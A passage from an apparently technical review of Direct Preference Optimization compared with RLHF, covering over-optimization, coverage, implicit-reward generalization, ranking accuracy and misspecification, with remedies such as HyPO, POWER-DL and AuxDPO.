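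Fisch and colleagues prove that this toy policy moves probability from the chosen answer towards repetitions of the word that most distinguishes it from the rejected answer. The effect is worse when the two answers are similar. A real language model uses context, so it usually won't just repeat one word, but the example shows how a correct label can make an unrated answer more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a slightly more realistic case, in which a small recurrent network made three choices in a row, each with three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three of these sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC at three values of beta. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences the network had never seen, often concentrating it on a few. The probability of the sequences in the pair tended to fall. Results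 varied between repeated runs, and one DPO run kept much of its probability on the chosen sequence. Such variation would be expected if many solutions fit equally well.

The researchers deliberately used only one pair, which is an extreme shortage of data. The sequences also have no true quality, so the experiment shows drift but can't show that the drift is harmful.

Shifting probability to answers outside the preference data may even help. Song and colleagues built a problem with 100 answers, each described by 16 numerical features, and made the true reward a weighted sum of those features. The preference data covered only the first 50 answers and left out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model raised the probability of that unseen best answer, while the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell. The features let both methods generalize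 correctly from the answers in the data to a better one outside it. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that win rates improved at first as the chosen answers became less likely, and declined only when the probability of those answers fell further.

Song and colleagues also removed the features, so that training on one answer gave the model no information about the others. The average probability of unseen answers still rose under DPO, although the data contained no evidence in their favor. This is puzzling because plain gradient descent on independent scores that start equal can't raise the share of the unseen answers, so the result must depend on some other detail of the set-up. The experiment with features is easier to interpret. It implies that drift towards unseen answers helps only to the extent that the model generalizes well from the answers it saw.

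Rafailov and colleagues suggest another way unseen text could matter. A language model writes one token at a time, and its raw score for each candidate token can be read as a forecast of the reward to come. The forecast for a half-written answer then depends on the forecasts for every possible next token, including tokens that never follow that text in the data. As beta shrinks, this dependence shifts from roughly an average over next tokens towards the single highest forecast, so one overestimated token can distort the forecasts for the text leading up to it. Reinforcement learning from fixed datasets has a well-known problem of this kind, but for DPO this is an interpretation that the experiments don't test directly.

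### What limits the drift in RLHF

Song and colleagues explain the difference between DPO and RLHF through coverage, or how well the reference model's answers represent those a trained policy might write. They measure it by the largest ratio π(y) / π_ref(y) over all prompts and answers. DPO's guarantee requires this ratio to be moderate for every possible policy, whereas RLHF's requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, provided that the learned reward is bounded.

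The proof uses three answers, A, B and C, and a reference model that never produces C. Suppose the rewards DPO learns for A and B are both too low by 0.01. The comparison between A and B is still exactly right. But with a beta of 0.1, each gets e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have, and the missing 9.5% goes to C. With a beta of 0.01, the same error sends 63% to C.

DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit, whereas RLHF developers routinely clip or normalize the reward model's scores. If the scores lie between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, RLHF can multiply the odds of one answer against another by at most e^20, or about 490 million. An answer with a starting probability of one in a trillion can't rise above about 0.05%, even if the reward model overrates it as much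 as possible.

The theorem is less decisive than it looks. In the counterexample, DPO's objective falls to minus infinity because the KL penalty is infinite for any answer that the reference model can't produce, however good the answer is. Real language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so the probability ratio in the penalty is enormous but finite. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give C an unlimited score.

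Their practical remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on answers that the policy is currently writing. Nobody labels these answers. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher GPT-4 win rate than DPO at a smaller distance from the reference model:

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
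| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

This suggests that part of DPO's problem is a lack of restraint, which can be fixed without new preference labels. But the table compares finished runs, and stopping DPO earlier might have closed some of the gap. HyPO also remained below published results for PPO, so restraint is probably not RLHF's only advantage.

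A reward model doesn't provide that restraint by itself. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), reinforcement learning without a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model over-optimized Pythia 6.9B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Ordinary RLHF, which includes the penalty, stayed stable at the same learning rate.

Coverage may not be the whole explanation either. Nguyen and colleagues describe a separate 2024 study in which Tang and colleagues compared training on fixed pairs with training on fresh samples. Both methods over-optimized, and training on fixed pairs did worse, but neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the gap.

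Nguyen and colleagues therefore focus on the squared term in the DPO loss, which is a poor substitute for the KL penalty once the policy has drifted. Their remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by

[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] · [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. If both answers have become 100 times less likely, the pair counts for one ten-thousandth of its original weight. Under ideal conditions, the weighted average equals the loss on pairs that the current policy would write, so the squared term behaves like a real KL penalty again.

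In their gold-reward experiment at low beta, this method avoided the late decline and settled at a KL divergence of about 30. It also had the highest average win rate of the methods they compared. But reweighting pairs can't add information about C, which appears in none of them. Nguyen and colleagues recognize that the method works partly as automatic early stopping, because pairs lose influence as the policy becomes less likely to produce their answers.

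### Bad luck in the data

Answers that appear only a few times in the data can also cause trouble. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study such answers in *Sail into the Headwind*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose true reward is one point lower than its competitor's still wins 27% of comparisons. This does no harm over hundreds of comparisons, but a worse answer that is compared only once may win and so have a perfect record.

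They call it Type I reward hacking when a poor answer wins a comparison by luck and the policy comes to favour it. In Type II, a good answer loses by luck, and training lowers its probability even though the initial model was right to favour it. For each type, they construct a case with three answers in which DPO and IPO, among other methods, end up clearly worse than the best available policy at least 10% of the time. Extra comparisons don't help if they all involve other answers.

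The policies in these cases can't move far from the initial model because their scores span a narrow range. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that the policy has avoided the problem, even though a large one was the main warning sign in the hump-shaped curves.

The term "reward hacking" fits Type I only loosely, because a rater did compare the poor answer and training passed the unlucky result on to the model. An explicit reward model could learn the same mistake from the same pair. In this report's terms, Type I is mostly reward misgeneralization caused by too little data, and a few more labels on the right answer would correct it.

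Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER-DL, changes the training objective by weighting each answer by the inverse of its length and adding a term that directly raises the probability of chosen answers. It also adjusts the labels during training so that rarely compared pairs have little effect, which mostly preserves the initial model's ranking of those answers. On Llama 3 8B with about 7,000 pairs from an existing dataset, POWER-DL reached a length-controlled win rate of 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 18.5% for DPO. When the initial model wrote the answers for the pairs, the gap was smaller, at 47.2% against 40.9%.

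They attribute the larger gain to the greater mismatch between the existing data and the initial model. But with a larger dataset of about 61,000 pairs, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.5 points with existing answers and 4.8 with the model's own. Most of the improvement on the small dataset also came without the adjusted labels. POWER-DL also treats length differently from DPO, so its benchmark results don't show how much of DPO's shortfall comes from unlucky comparisons.

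### Infinite rewards

Another problem arises when two answers are compared only once. Fisch and colleagues trace it to the size of the implicit reward. DPO keeps pushing the reward gap between the two answers towards infinity, and each further step can change how likely the model is to give other answers. Training usually stops before the gap becomes extreme, but the loss doesn't determine a good point to stop.

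Their remedy brings back a reward model without bringing back reinforcement learning. It first trains an explicit reward model on the pairs, then trains the policy to reproduce that model's reward gap on each pair, by minimizing

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)²

Here m is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. A reward gap of two now gives the policy a target of m = 2. This method is called reward model distillation. A cautious version also penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to answers that the reference model would write.

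To test it, Fisch and colleagues relabelled Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model and selected training sets that varied in how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the time. They report that distillation, especially the cautious version, clearly beat DPO and IPO on biased data and performed about as well as them on unbiased data.

Finite targets remove the incentive to widen margins forever, but they don't determine what happens to C, because the squared loss still depends only on differences between answers in the training pairs. Fisch and colleagues' proof that distillation finds the best policy requires pairs that cover every possible answer, although the reward model can score these pairs without human labels. With only the original preference pairs, the policy can still match every reward gap while putting most of its probability on answers outside those pairs.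 The cautious version discourages this through its penalty, not through the reward model.

### Is this exploitation?

In RLHF, the policy exploits the reward model through a feedback loop. The reward model scores a new answer too highly, and training leads the policy to write more answers like it. DPO has no such loop, because it never scores an answer outside the dataset during training.

There is still a case for using the name. With or without a separate reward model, quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. The token-level interpretation also suggests that DPO uses the model's own predictions for unseen text, which would be a weak substitute for querying a reward model. On a broad definition, exploitation only requires optimization to move the policy towards answers whose learned reward is too high.

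That broad definition is of little use in DPO, where every bad answer that gains probability automatically counts as overrated. In RLHF, a researcher can find an overrated answer, correct the reward model's score for it and check whether a newly trained policy still favours it. DPO has no separate score to correct, so the researcher has to either add a comparison that includes the answer or restrain the policy without judging the answer's quality, as HyPO does.

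"Over-optimization" is therefore the right term for what happens in DPO, because it means a measured fall in quality, whatever the cause. "Exploitation" is better kept for training that scores new answers. DPO instead generalizes poorly to answers that nobody rated, and its loss makes this worse by letting probability shift towards them. If a trait appears mainly in such answers, we can't tell from the preference labels alone whether the raters would have wanted it.

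## Does the implicit reward generalize worse than a separately trained reward model?

The implicit reward usually generalizes worse than a separately trained reward model. When researchers train both on the same preference pairs, the implicit reward tends to rank unseen pairs less accurately. But the size of the gap varies a lot between experiments, and in some tests on maths and code the implicit reward does better.

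Accuracy here means the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward, so guessing would score 50%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of reward in the chat models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on one of three datasets. Chatbot Arena contains people's votes between two chatbots' answers, HH-RLHF contains human judgements of an Anthropic assistant, and UltraFeedback contains labels from GPT-4. They tested the rewards on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

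| Training pairs | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

The implicit and explicit rewards performed about equally well on familiar data. On the other datasets, the explicit reward had the higher average for all nine combinations of model and training set, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Both lost at least ten points on average when the dataset changed, which is far more than the difference between them. An explicit reward model therefore judges unfamiliar answers somewhat better than the implicit reward does, but still not well.

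A new dataset changes the prompts and the answers together, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately, using Gemma 2B. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles that the same people had labelled. They changed the answers by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts but having Llama 3 8B models write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward was more accurate in both cases. The second case is closer to policy drift, where the prompts stay the same while the answers change.

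The implicit reward sometimes scored higher than the separately trained reward model. In the breakdown by test set for Gemma 2B, it did so on four of the fifteen unfamiliar combinations, but never by more than 1.3 points. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning, it averaged 60.1% against 56.3% after training on Chatbot Arena. After training on either of the other datasets, it trailed by about six or seven points.

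The experiment compares two tuned training recipes, because the explicit models trained for one pass over the data, while the DPO models trained for two passes at a lower learning rate. Comparisons between published models are even harder to interpret. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 8B model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while four explicit reward models of similar size ranked between 61.9% and 70.0% correctly. The models were trained on different data, which could explain the whole difference.

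### The same data, loss and starting model

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by starting both rewards from the same language model and training them on the same 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with the same loss and schedule. The explicit version adds a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole answer into a score. The implicit version uses the answer's probability instead.

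They repeated this with six models of one to eight billion parameters and three random seeds. Both kinds of reward ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so any gap in accuracy on new pairs comes from a difference in how the rewards generalize.

The basic test used 200 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 also rewrote the answers in those pairs with as little overlap in wording as possible and translated them into French and Spanish. Three more test sets covered maths and code.

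| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that an implicit reward depends more on surface wording. The chat results support this less directly than they may seem to, because paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by almost the same amount (6.5 points for the explicit one and 6.7 for the implicit one), and translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more. The implicit reward was already 10.6 points less accurate on the original answers.

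They reply that ordinary test answers are also a kind of rewording, since these resemble the training answers in meaning but not in exact words. That is plausible, but a general weakness in the implicit reward would produce the same gap. The implicit reward also had less accuracy to lose before reaching 50%.

A second experiment, with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, gives clearer evidence. Both rewards ranked about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly, but on RewardBench's maths pairs the explicit reward reached 98.8% and the implicit one only 51.5%. The implicit reward trained on UltraFeedback had reached 73.7% on the same RewardBench pairs, so training on chat prepared it better for them than training on maths did. The implicit reward trained on RewardMATH seems to have learned something specific to how that dataset's answers look. A general weakness can't easily explain the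 result, because it matched the explicit reward on the held-out RewardMATH pairs.

The gap on familiar chat data is also much larger here than in the earlier study. With UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most 2.7 points for any model. They trained on roughly 100,000 pairs, fifty times as many as here. The larger dataset may have narrowed the gap by exposing the models to more ways of wording a good answer, but the two experiments also used different models and training schedules.

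### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues work out what one training step on a preference pair does to the reward of an answer outside that pair. They simplify by holding the network's internal representations fixed, so that only its last layer learns. For an explicit reward, the change is proportional to

h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

Here h is the vector the network computes for a prompt and answer together, and the dot is an inner product, which is larger when two vectors point in similar directions. The new answer's reward rises if its vector is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so training can raise the reward of an answer that shares no words with the chosen one.

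An implicit reward behaves differently from a separately trained reward model. Suppose answers are single words, and the training pair marks "yes" as chosen and "no" as rejected. Each step raises the model's raw score for "yes" and lowers its score for "no", but leaves the scores for "sure" and "never" unchanged. The probabilities of "sure" and "never" still change, because all probabilities must add up to one, but both change by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore remain equal however long training continues, and the model never learns that "sure" is the better answer.

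Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers, the implicit reward's accuracy on words absent from training stays at 50%, while a separately trained reward model can rank those words correctly if its representations separate good words from bad ones.

With longer answers, the changes no longer cancel. The formula for the implicit reward has a term for each pairing of a word in the new answer with a word in the training answers. When the new answer uses the same word as the chosen answer in a similar context, its reward goes up. When it uses a different word that would have fitted equally well, its reward can go down, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the other. Training can therefore lower the reward of a good paraphrase while raising the reward of the answer it paraphrases.

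They tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The chosen answers agreed in one of four fixed phrasings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answers disagreed. Four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned to rank these pairs perfectly under both kinds of reward. When the researchers switched to new phrasings, such as "My response would be absolutely" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

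Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score that far below it means training had led the implicit rewards to rank the new phrasings in the wrong order. This is an extreme case because there were only a handful of templates, and the paraphrased UltraFeedback answers showed no effect this large. But these experiments didn't hold the representations fixed, so they show that the mechanism still operates when the whole network is trained.

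Razin and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for the gap, using Llama 3.1 8B. The first was that an implicit reward depends on the network's representations of half-finished answers, so they built an explicit reward that averaged over those too. The second was that an implicit reward uses a reference model, so they trained one without it. The gap remained in both cases.

If wording is the main cause, a DPO-trained model is more likely than an explicit reward model to learn to favour particular phrases that happened to appear in chosen answers, and to miss the same quality when it is worded differently. An explicit model that overrates vague answers may do so whatever words they use. A single set of matched pairs could therefore give a misleading result, so a careful test would present the same contrast in several phrasings. But wording doesn't account for the implicit reward's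 lead on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues expect that other factors are involved.

### Is the implicit reward worse because generating is harder than judging?

Swamy and colleagues' rival explanation is that recognizing a good summary is often easier than writing one, and that neural networks seem to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. An explicit reward model only has to learn to judge summaries, but in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so learning the reward means learning to write them.

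The argument builds on the token-level view of DPO, in which a model's score for each token is a prediction of future reward. An explicit reward model scores only the finished text. In principle, the two kinds of score contain the same information. Computing a reward from token scores is easy, but the reverse requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and compared three rewards, using the same data and starting model for each: an explicit reward, DPO's implicit reward, and the policy's log-probability without a reference model. The explicit reward ranked held-out pairs most accurately, and DPO's implicit reward ranked them least accurately. They also used each reward to pick the best of n summaries, and when n was large, the quality of the picks followed the same order. A reward model much smaller than the policy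 worked almost as well for this as one the same size as the policy, which fits the idea that judging summaries is fairly simple.

If their explanation is right, a separate reward model should stop being useful when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. To test this, they sampled new summaries from DPO-trained models, ranked them with a separate reward model, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. This improved the models on ordinary summaries, even though it used no new human labels. On two-word summaries, which take hardly any planning to write, it raised the win rate by only about one point.

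Another version of the experiment replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's words follow a human-written reference. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. In this version, the extra round of training gave no benefit. Another pass of ordinary DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the models hadn't reached a ceiling.

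Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain why policies trained with a separate reward model write better, but they dispute that it explains why implicit rewards rank less accurately. A model's implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could rank answers perfectly and still produce a correct one only about once in seven million attempts.

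Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 pairs, each with a valid and an invalid route through a network of ten points. On new networks, the implicit reward identified the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. When the implicitly trained models were asked to write a route, every attempt was wrong, even for networks in the training set.

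This undermines the claim that an implicit reward is inaccurate because its model must also learn to generate, but it doesn't show that reliance on wording is the cause. In this task the exact tokens determine whether a route is valid, so a reward that depends heavily on tokens has no disadvantage.

The two groups also measured different things. The tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L compared the quality of what policies wrote, while the Hamiltonian test compared rankings, so each explanation could be right for what was measured. The wording explanation has more support for ranking errors, because it predicted that a reward could rank reworded answers backwards. The difficulty of generation gives no reason to expect that.

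### Ranking a pair is not the same as writing an answer

A policy can have a perfect implicit reward and be more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. In the earlier example, the reference model strongly favoured the rejected answer, and the optimal policy remained nearly seven times as likely to write it as the chosen one. The implicit reward would still rank that pair correctly, because it reflects only how much each answer's probability differs from its probability under the reference model.

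Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Most of the models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On validation pairs from AlpacaFarm, two DPO-trained models, Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, each scored 42%. These scores are low partly because every additional word lowers an answer's total probability, and chosen answers are usually longer. After dividing by length, the scores were 54% and 53%. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, did no better, scoring 40% before the adjustment and 53% after.

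With perfect training, the shift in each pair would depend on how strongly the raters agree. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the ideal policy multiplies its odds relative to the rejected answer by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β). With β = 0.1, a 60% majority multiplies those odds by about 58.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to estimate the ranking accuracy that each model could have reached. The median estimate for both DPO models, over a range of betas and without the length adjustment, was 99%, so the reference model can't explain scores of 42%. But the estimate assumes perfect training on the same pairs used in the test. These models may have been trained on quite different pairs, so some of the shortfall could be ordinary failure to generalize.

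Unfamiliar data isn't the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues report that DPO and RLHF don't produce high ranking accuracy even on the training data. They find that DPO rarely reverses an order that the reference model has wrong, which fits the earlier point that its gradient weakens as the margin grows. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers are both 200 tokens long, and the reference model gives the rejected one a log probability that is higher by an average of 0.15 per token. The rejected answer is then e^30 times as likely overall. With a beta of 0.1, DPO has to widen the margin to 3 before the chosen answer overtakes it. By then the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05, and the gradient is less than a tenth as strong as it was at the start.

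This finding is consistent with the implicit rewards ranking more than 99% of their training pairs correctly. An implicit reward ranks a pair correctly if training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, while ranking accuracy also depends on their relative probabilities before training.

Neither measure shows what a model will write on its own, because both compare two fixed answers that the model may almost never produce. The models in the Hamiltonian experiment recognized valid routes almost every time but never wrote one. Improving one measure can also make another worse. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), two DPO variants designed to keep the chosen answers probable lost more implicit-reward accuracy than the other methods tested. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the policy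 is close to the reference model, then move in opposite directions.

Matched pairs can therefore show whether DPO has taught a model to favour longer answers when the raters were indifferent. Even if the implicit reward shows no such bias, the model may still write answers that are too long, and the only way to find out is to sample its answers.

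## Can DPO produce unwanted behaviour from perfect preference data?

DPO can produce unwanted behaviour even when raters label every pair faithfully, the data are unlimited and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. This can happen when no setting of the model's parameters gives an implicit reward that matches the raters' true reward, a condition known as misspecification. The policy DPO learns is then a compromise that depends on which pairs the raters compared. Misspecification differs from over-optimization, which arose partly because the loss left too many policies to choose from.

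### A weighted compromise

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They show that, with unlimited labels, minimizing the DPO loss is the same as minimizing

sum over pairs of n(y₁, y₂) · KL(p*(y₁, y₂) ‖ p_θ(y₁, y₂))

Here n is the number of times raters compare the two answers, p* is the true chance that a rater prefers y₁, and p_θ is the same chance computed from the implicit reward. The result follows because the DPO loss equals this sum plus a term that depends only on the raters.

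If some policy brings every divergence to zero, DPO finds it regardless of how often raters compare each pair. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the pairs that raters compare most often have the most influence. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. The rewards that the model can express form a surface, the true reward lies off it, and DPO picks the nearest point on the surface, with distance weighted by how often each pair is compared.

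They consider misspecification typical because even a model with billions of parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. This shows that the true reward can lie off the surface, but not that it lies far enough away to matter.

### Three answers and one parameter

Their example has one prompt and three answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, t, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

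e^t, e^(−t), 1

Training starts at t = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. Suppose answer 1 is long, answer 2 is short and answer 3 is of medium length, so that t controls how much the policy favours length. (These lengths don't come from the paper.) Raters like the short answer best, perhaps because it is crisp, then the long one, because it is complete, and the medium one least.

Apart from a constant that cancels, the implicit rewards are βt for the long answer, −βt for the short one and 0 for the medium one. Relative to the medium answer, the true rewards are 1 for the long answer and 2 for the short one. Matching the long answer's reward requires βt = 1 and matching the short answer's requires βt = −2, so no value of t matches both.

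Now suppose almost all comparisons are between the long and medium answers. Raters prefer the long one 73% of the time, as they should, and DPO reproduces this with βt = 1, so t = 0.1 when β = 10. The long answer becomes more likely, the short answer becomes less likely, and the expected reward falls from 2.000 to about 1.968.

The table shows what happens with other mixes of comparisons. Its figures for β = 10 were calculated from the paper's formulas, and Gopalan and colleagues do not report them.

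| Comparisons | t | Long answer | Short answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.000 |
| Almost all long against medium | 0.100 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 1.968 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.043 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 2.014 |
| Almost all long against short | −0.050 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 2.017 |
| Almost all short against medium | −0.200 | 26.9% | 40.2% | 2.073 |
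| True reward optimized directly | −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 2.018 |

The last row shows what RLHF would achieve with an accurate reward model and the same one-parameter policy. Gopalan and colleagues' approximation for large betas gives almost the same result, with t = −0.05 and an expected reward of about 2.017. Exact RLHF can't reduce the expected reward when the reward model is accurate. The starting policy has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well after its penalty is subtracted must have at least as much expected reward.

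The mix of comparisons also affects how far the policy moves. When almost all comparisons are between the short and medium answers, DPO moves the policy in the right direction but nearly four times as far as RLHF would. The expected reward is higher, but after the KL penalty the policy scores about 1.94, which is worse than not training.

DPO favours the long answer over the short one once long-against-medium pairs make up about 65% of the data, if the other two kinds of pair are equally common. This threshold is the same for every β, but a low β makes the result more extreme. With β = 0.1 and almost all comparisons between long and medium, DPO gives the long answer more than 99.9% of the time, with an expected reward of about 2. Optimizing the true reward would give the short answer almost every time, with an expected reward close to 3.

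Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with weights of 50 for long against medium and 5 for each of the other pairs. DPO gave the long answer 47% of the time and the short answer 21%. With equal weights, it gave the short answer 48% of the time. IPO also reversed the raters' order with the unequal weights and recovered it with the equal ones, so the problem isn't specific to DPO's loss.

The starting policy gives each answer a one-in-three chance, so no trained policy can make any answer more than three times as likely. This is good coverage by Song and colleagues' measure, yet DPO still makes the policy worse. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk about the paper, Gopalan warns that nobody can predict in general whether the outcome will be good or bad. The outcome is easy to predict in this example because the true rewards are known, but developers training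 a real model don't have them.

### AuxDPO

To fix this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each answer in a preference pair. The finished policy doesn't use these offsets, but during training they let the loss account for parts of the true reward that the policy can't express.

Without a constraint, the offsets could fit all the preferences and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that wouldn't change the policy RLHF would choose near the reference model. In the example, the long and short answers must share an offset, while the medium answer can have a different one. The offsets can then fit how the medium answer compares with the other two, so t depends only on the gap between long and short. That gap requires 2βt = −1, or t = −0.05 when β = 10. With unlimited data, the mix of pairs no longer matters,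 provided raters compare long with short directly or compare both with medium.

This guarantee holds only when beta is large. In the three-answer runs, AuxDPO reached t = −0.50 with both sets of weights and raised the expected reward from 2.00 to 2.20. The DPO results in those runs imply a beta of one. At that beta, optimizing the true reward exactly would give t ≈ −1.0 and an expected reward of about 2.42, so AuxDPO moved the policy only about half as far as RLHF would.

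Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some runs trained and tested on the same benchmark, while others trained on UltraFeedback and tested on a different benchmark. In all twelve comparisons, AuxDPO improved the models' accuracy at choosing the better answer more than DPO did. They then had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, after training on UltraFeedback. It got 39.3% right with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, up from 25.4% before training.

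These gains don't show that misspecification limited DPO's performance, because AuxDPO's two free numbers per pair could also absorb noisy labels or reduce the pressure to widen margins without limit. If misspecification were the main problem, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are trainable. Gopalan and colleagues report a clear advantage when they trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter, but AuxDPO also did better when every parameter was trainable.

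There is also some evidence that large models may have enough capacity to fit ordinary preference datasets. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit rewards ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. However, ranking pairs correctly is easier than matching the true rewards, and a single label per pair doesn't show how strongly raters agree. The three-answer example proves that DPO can fail in this way, but how often this happens in large models is unknown.

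### When the reward model is the weaker part

RLHF does better in the three-answer example because its reward model is accurate. Suppose the reward model were as limited as the policy and could only score the long, short and medium answers as u, −u and 0. It would learn u = 1 from the same comparisons, and RLHF would also end up at t = 0.1.

Shi and colleagues work through the possible combinations, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. They judge each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

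| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the ideal policy** | Both methods reach the ideal | DPO reaches the ideal; RLHF may fall short |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may fall short | Either can win; they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

To show how DPO can fall short, Shi and colleagues use the same kind of one-parameter policy but make the long and short answers equally good and the medium answer worse. Comparisons between long and medium push t up, and comparisons between short and medium push it down equally hard, so DPO leaves the policy at its starting point, where it gives the medium answer a third of the time. RLHF with an accurate reward model and a low beta can move t to either extreme, which makes the medium answer rare.

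The result reverses if the reward model has the same limitation. If the medium answer's score must be the average of the other two, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. RLHF then has nothing to optimize, so its policy stays at the starting point. DPO with a fully flexible policy avoids this error because it has no separate reward model, and it learns from the same comparisons that the medium answer is worse.

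When the reward model and the policy are both limited, a more expressive reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a more expressive reward model makes RLHF do worse than DPO, because the learned reward is twice as large as the true one and pushes the restricted policy too far. By direct calculation, the difference is less than a hundred-thousandth of a reward point. The proof shows that RLHF can do worse in this setting, but not that the difference is ever large enough to notice.

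In practice, they expect the policy to be the weaker part more often because, much as Swamy and colleagues argue, predicting reward at every token is harder than scoring a finished answer.

Shi and colleagues tested the four combinations using GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with an existing harmlessness model as the gold reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its network, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

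RLHF did better with the limited policy and the gold reward, while DPO did better with the full policy and the limited reward model. When both were limited, RLHF did worse, which the paper attributes to an especially weak reward model. With neither limited, theory predicts equal performance at the optimum, but RLHF began to outperform DPO as the reward was scaled up.

These results match the predicted directions, but they aren't a clean test of ordinary DPO. The DPO runs used fresh pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled with exact preferences from the gold reward. RLHF had no access to the gold reward when it used the limited reward model, so part of DPO's advantage may have come from better labels. The RLHF runs also replaced PPO with a more stable regression loss.

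### When data are limited

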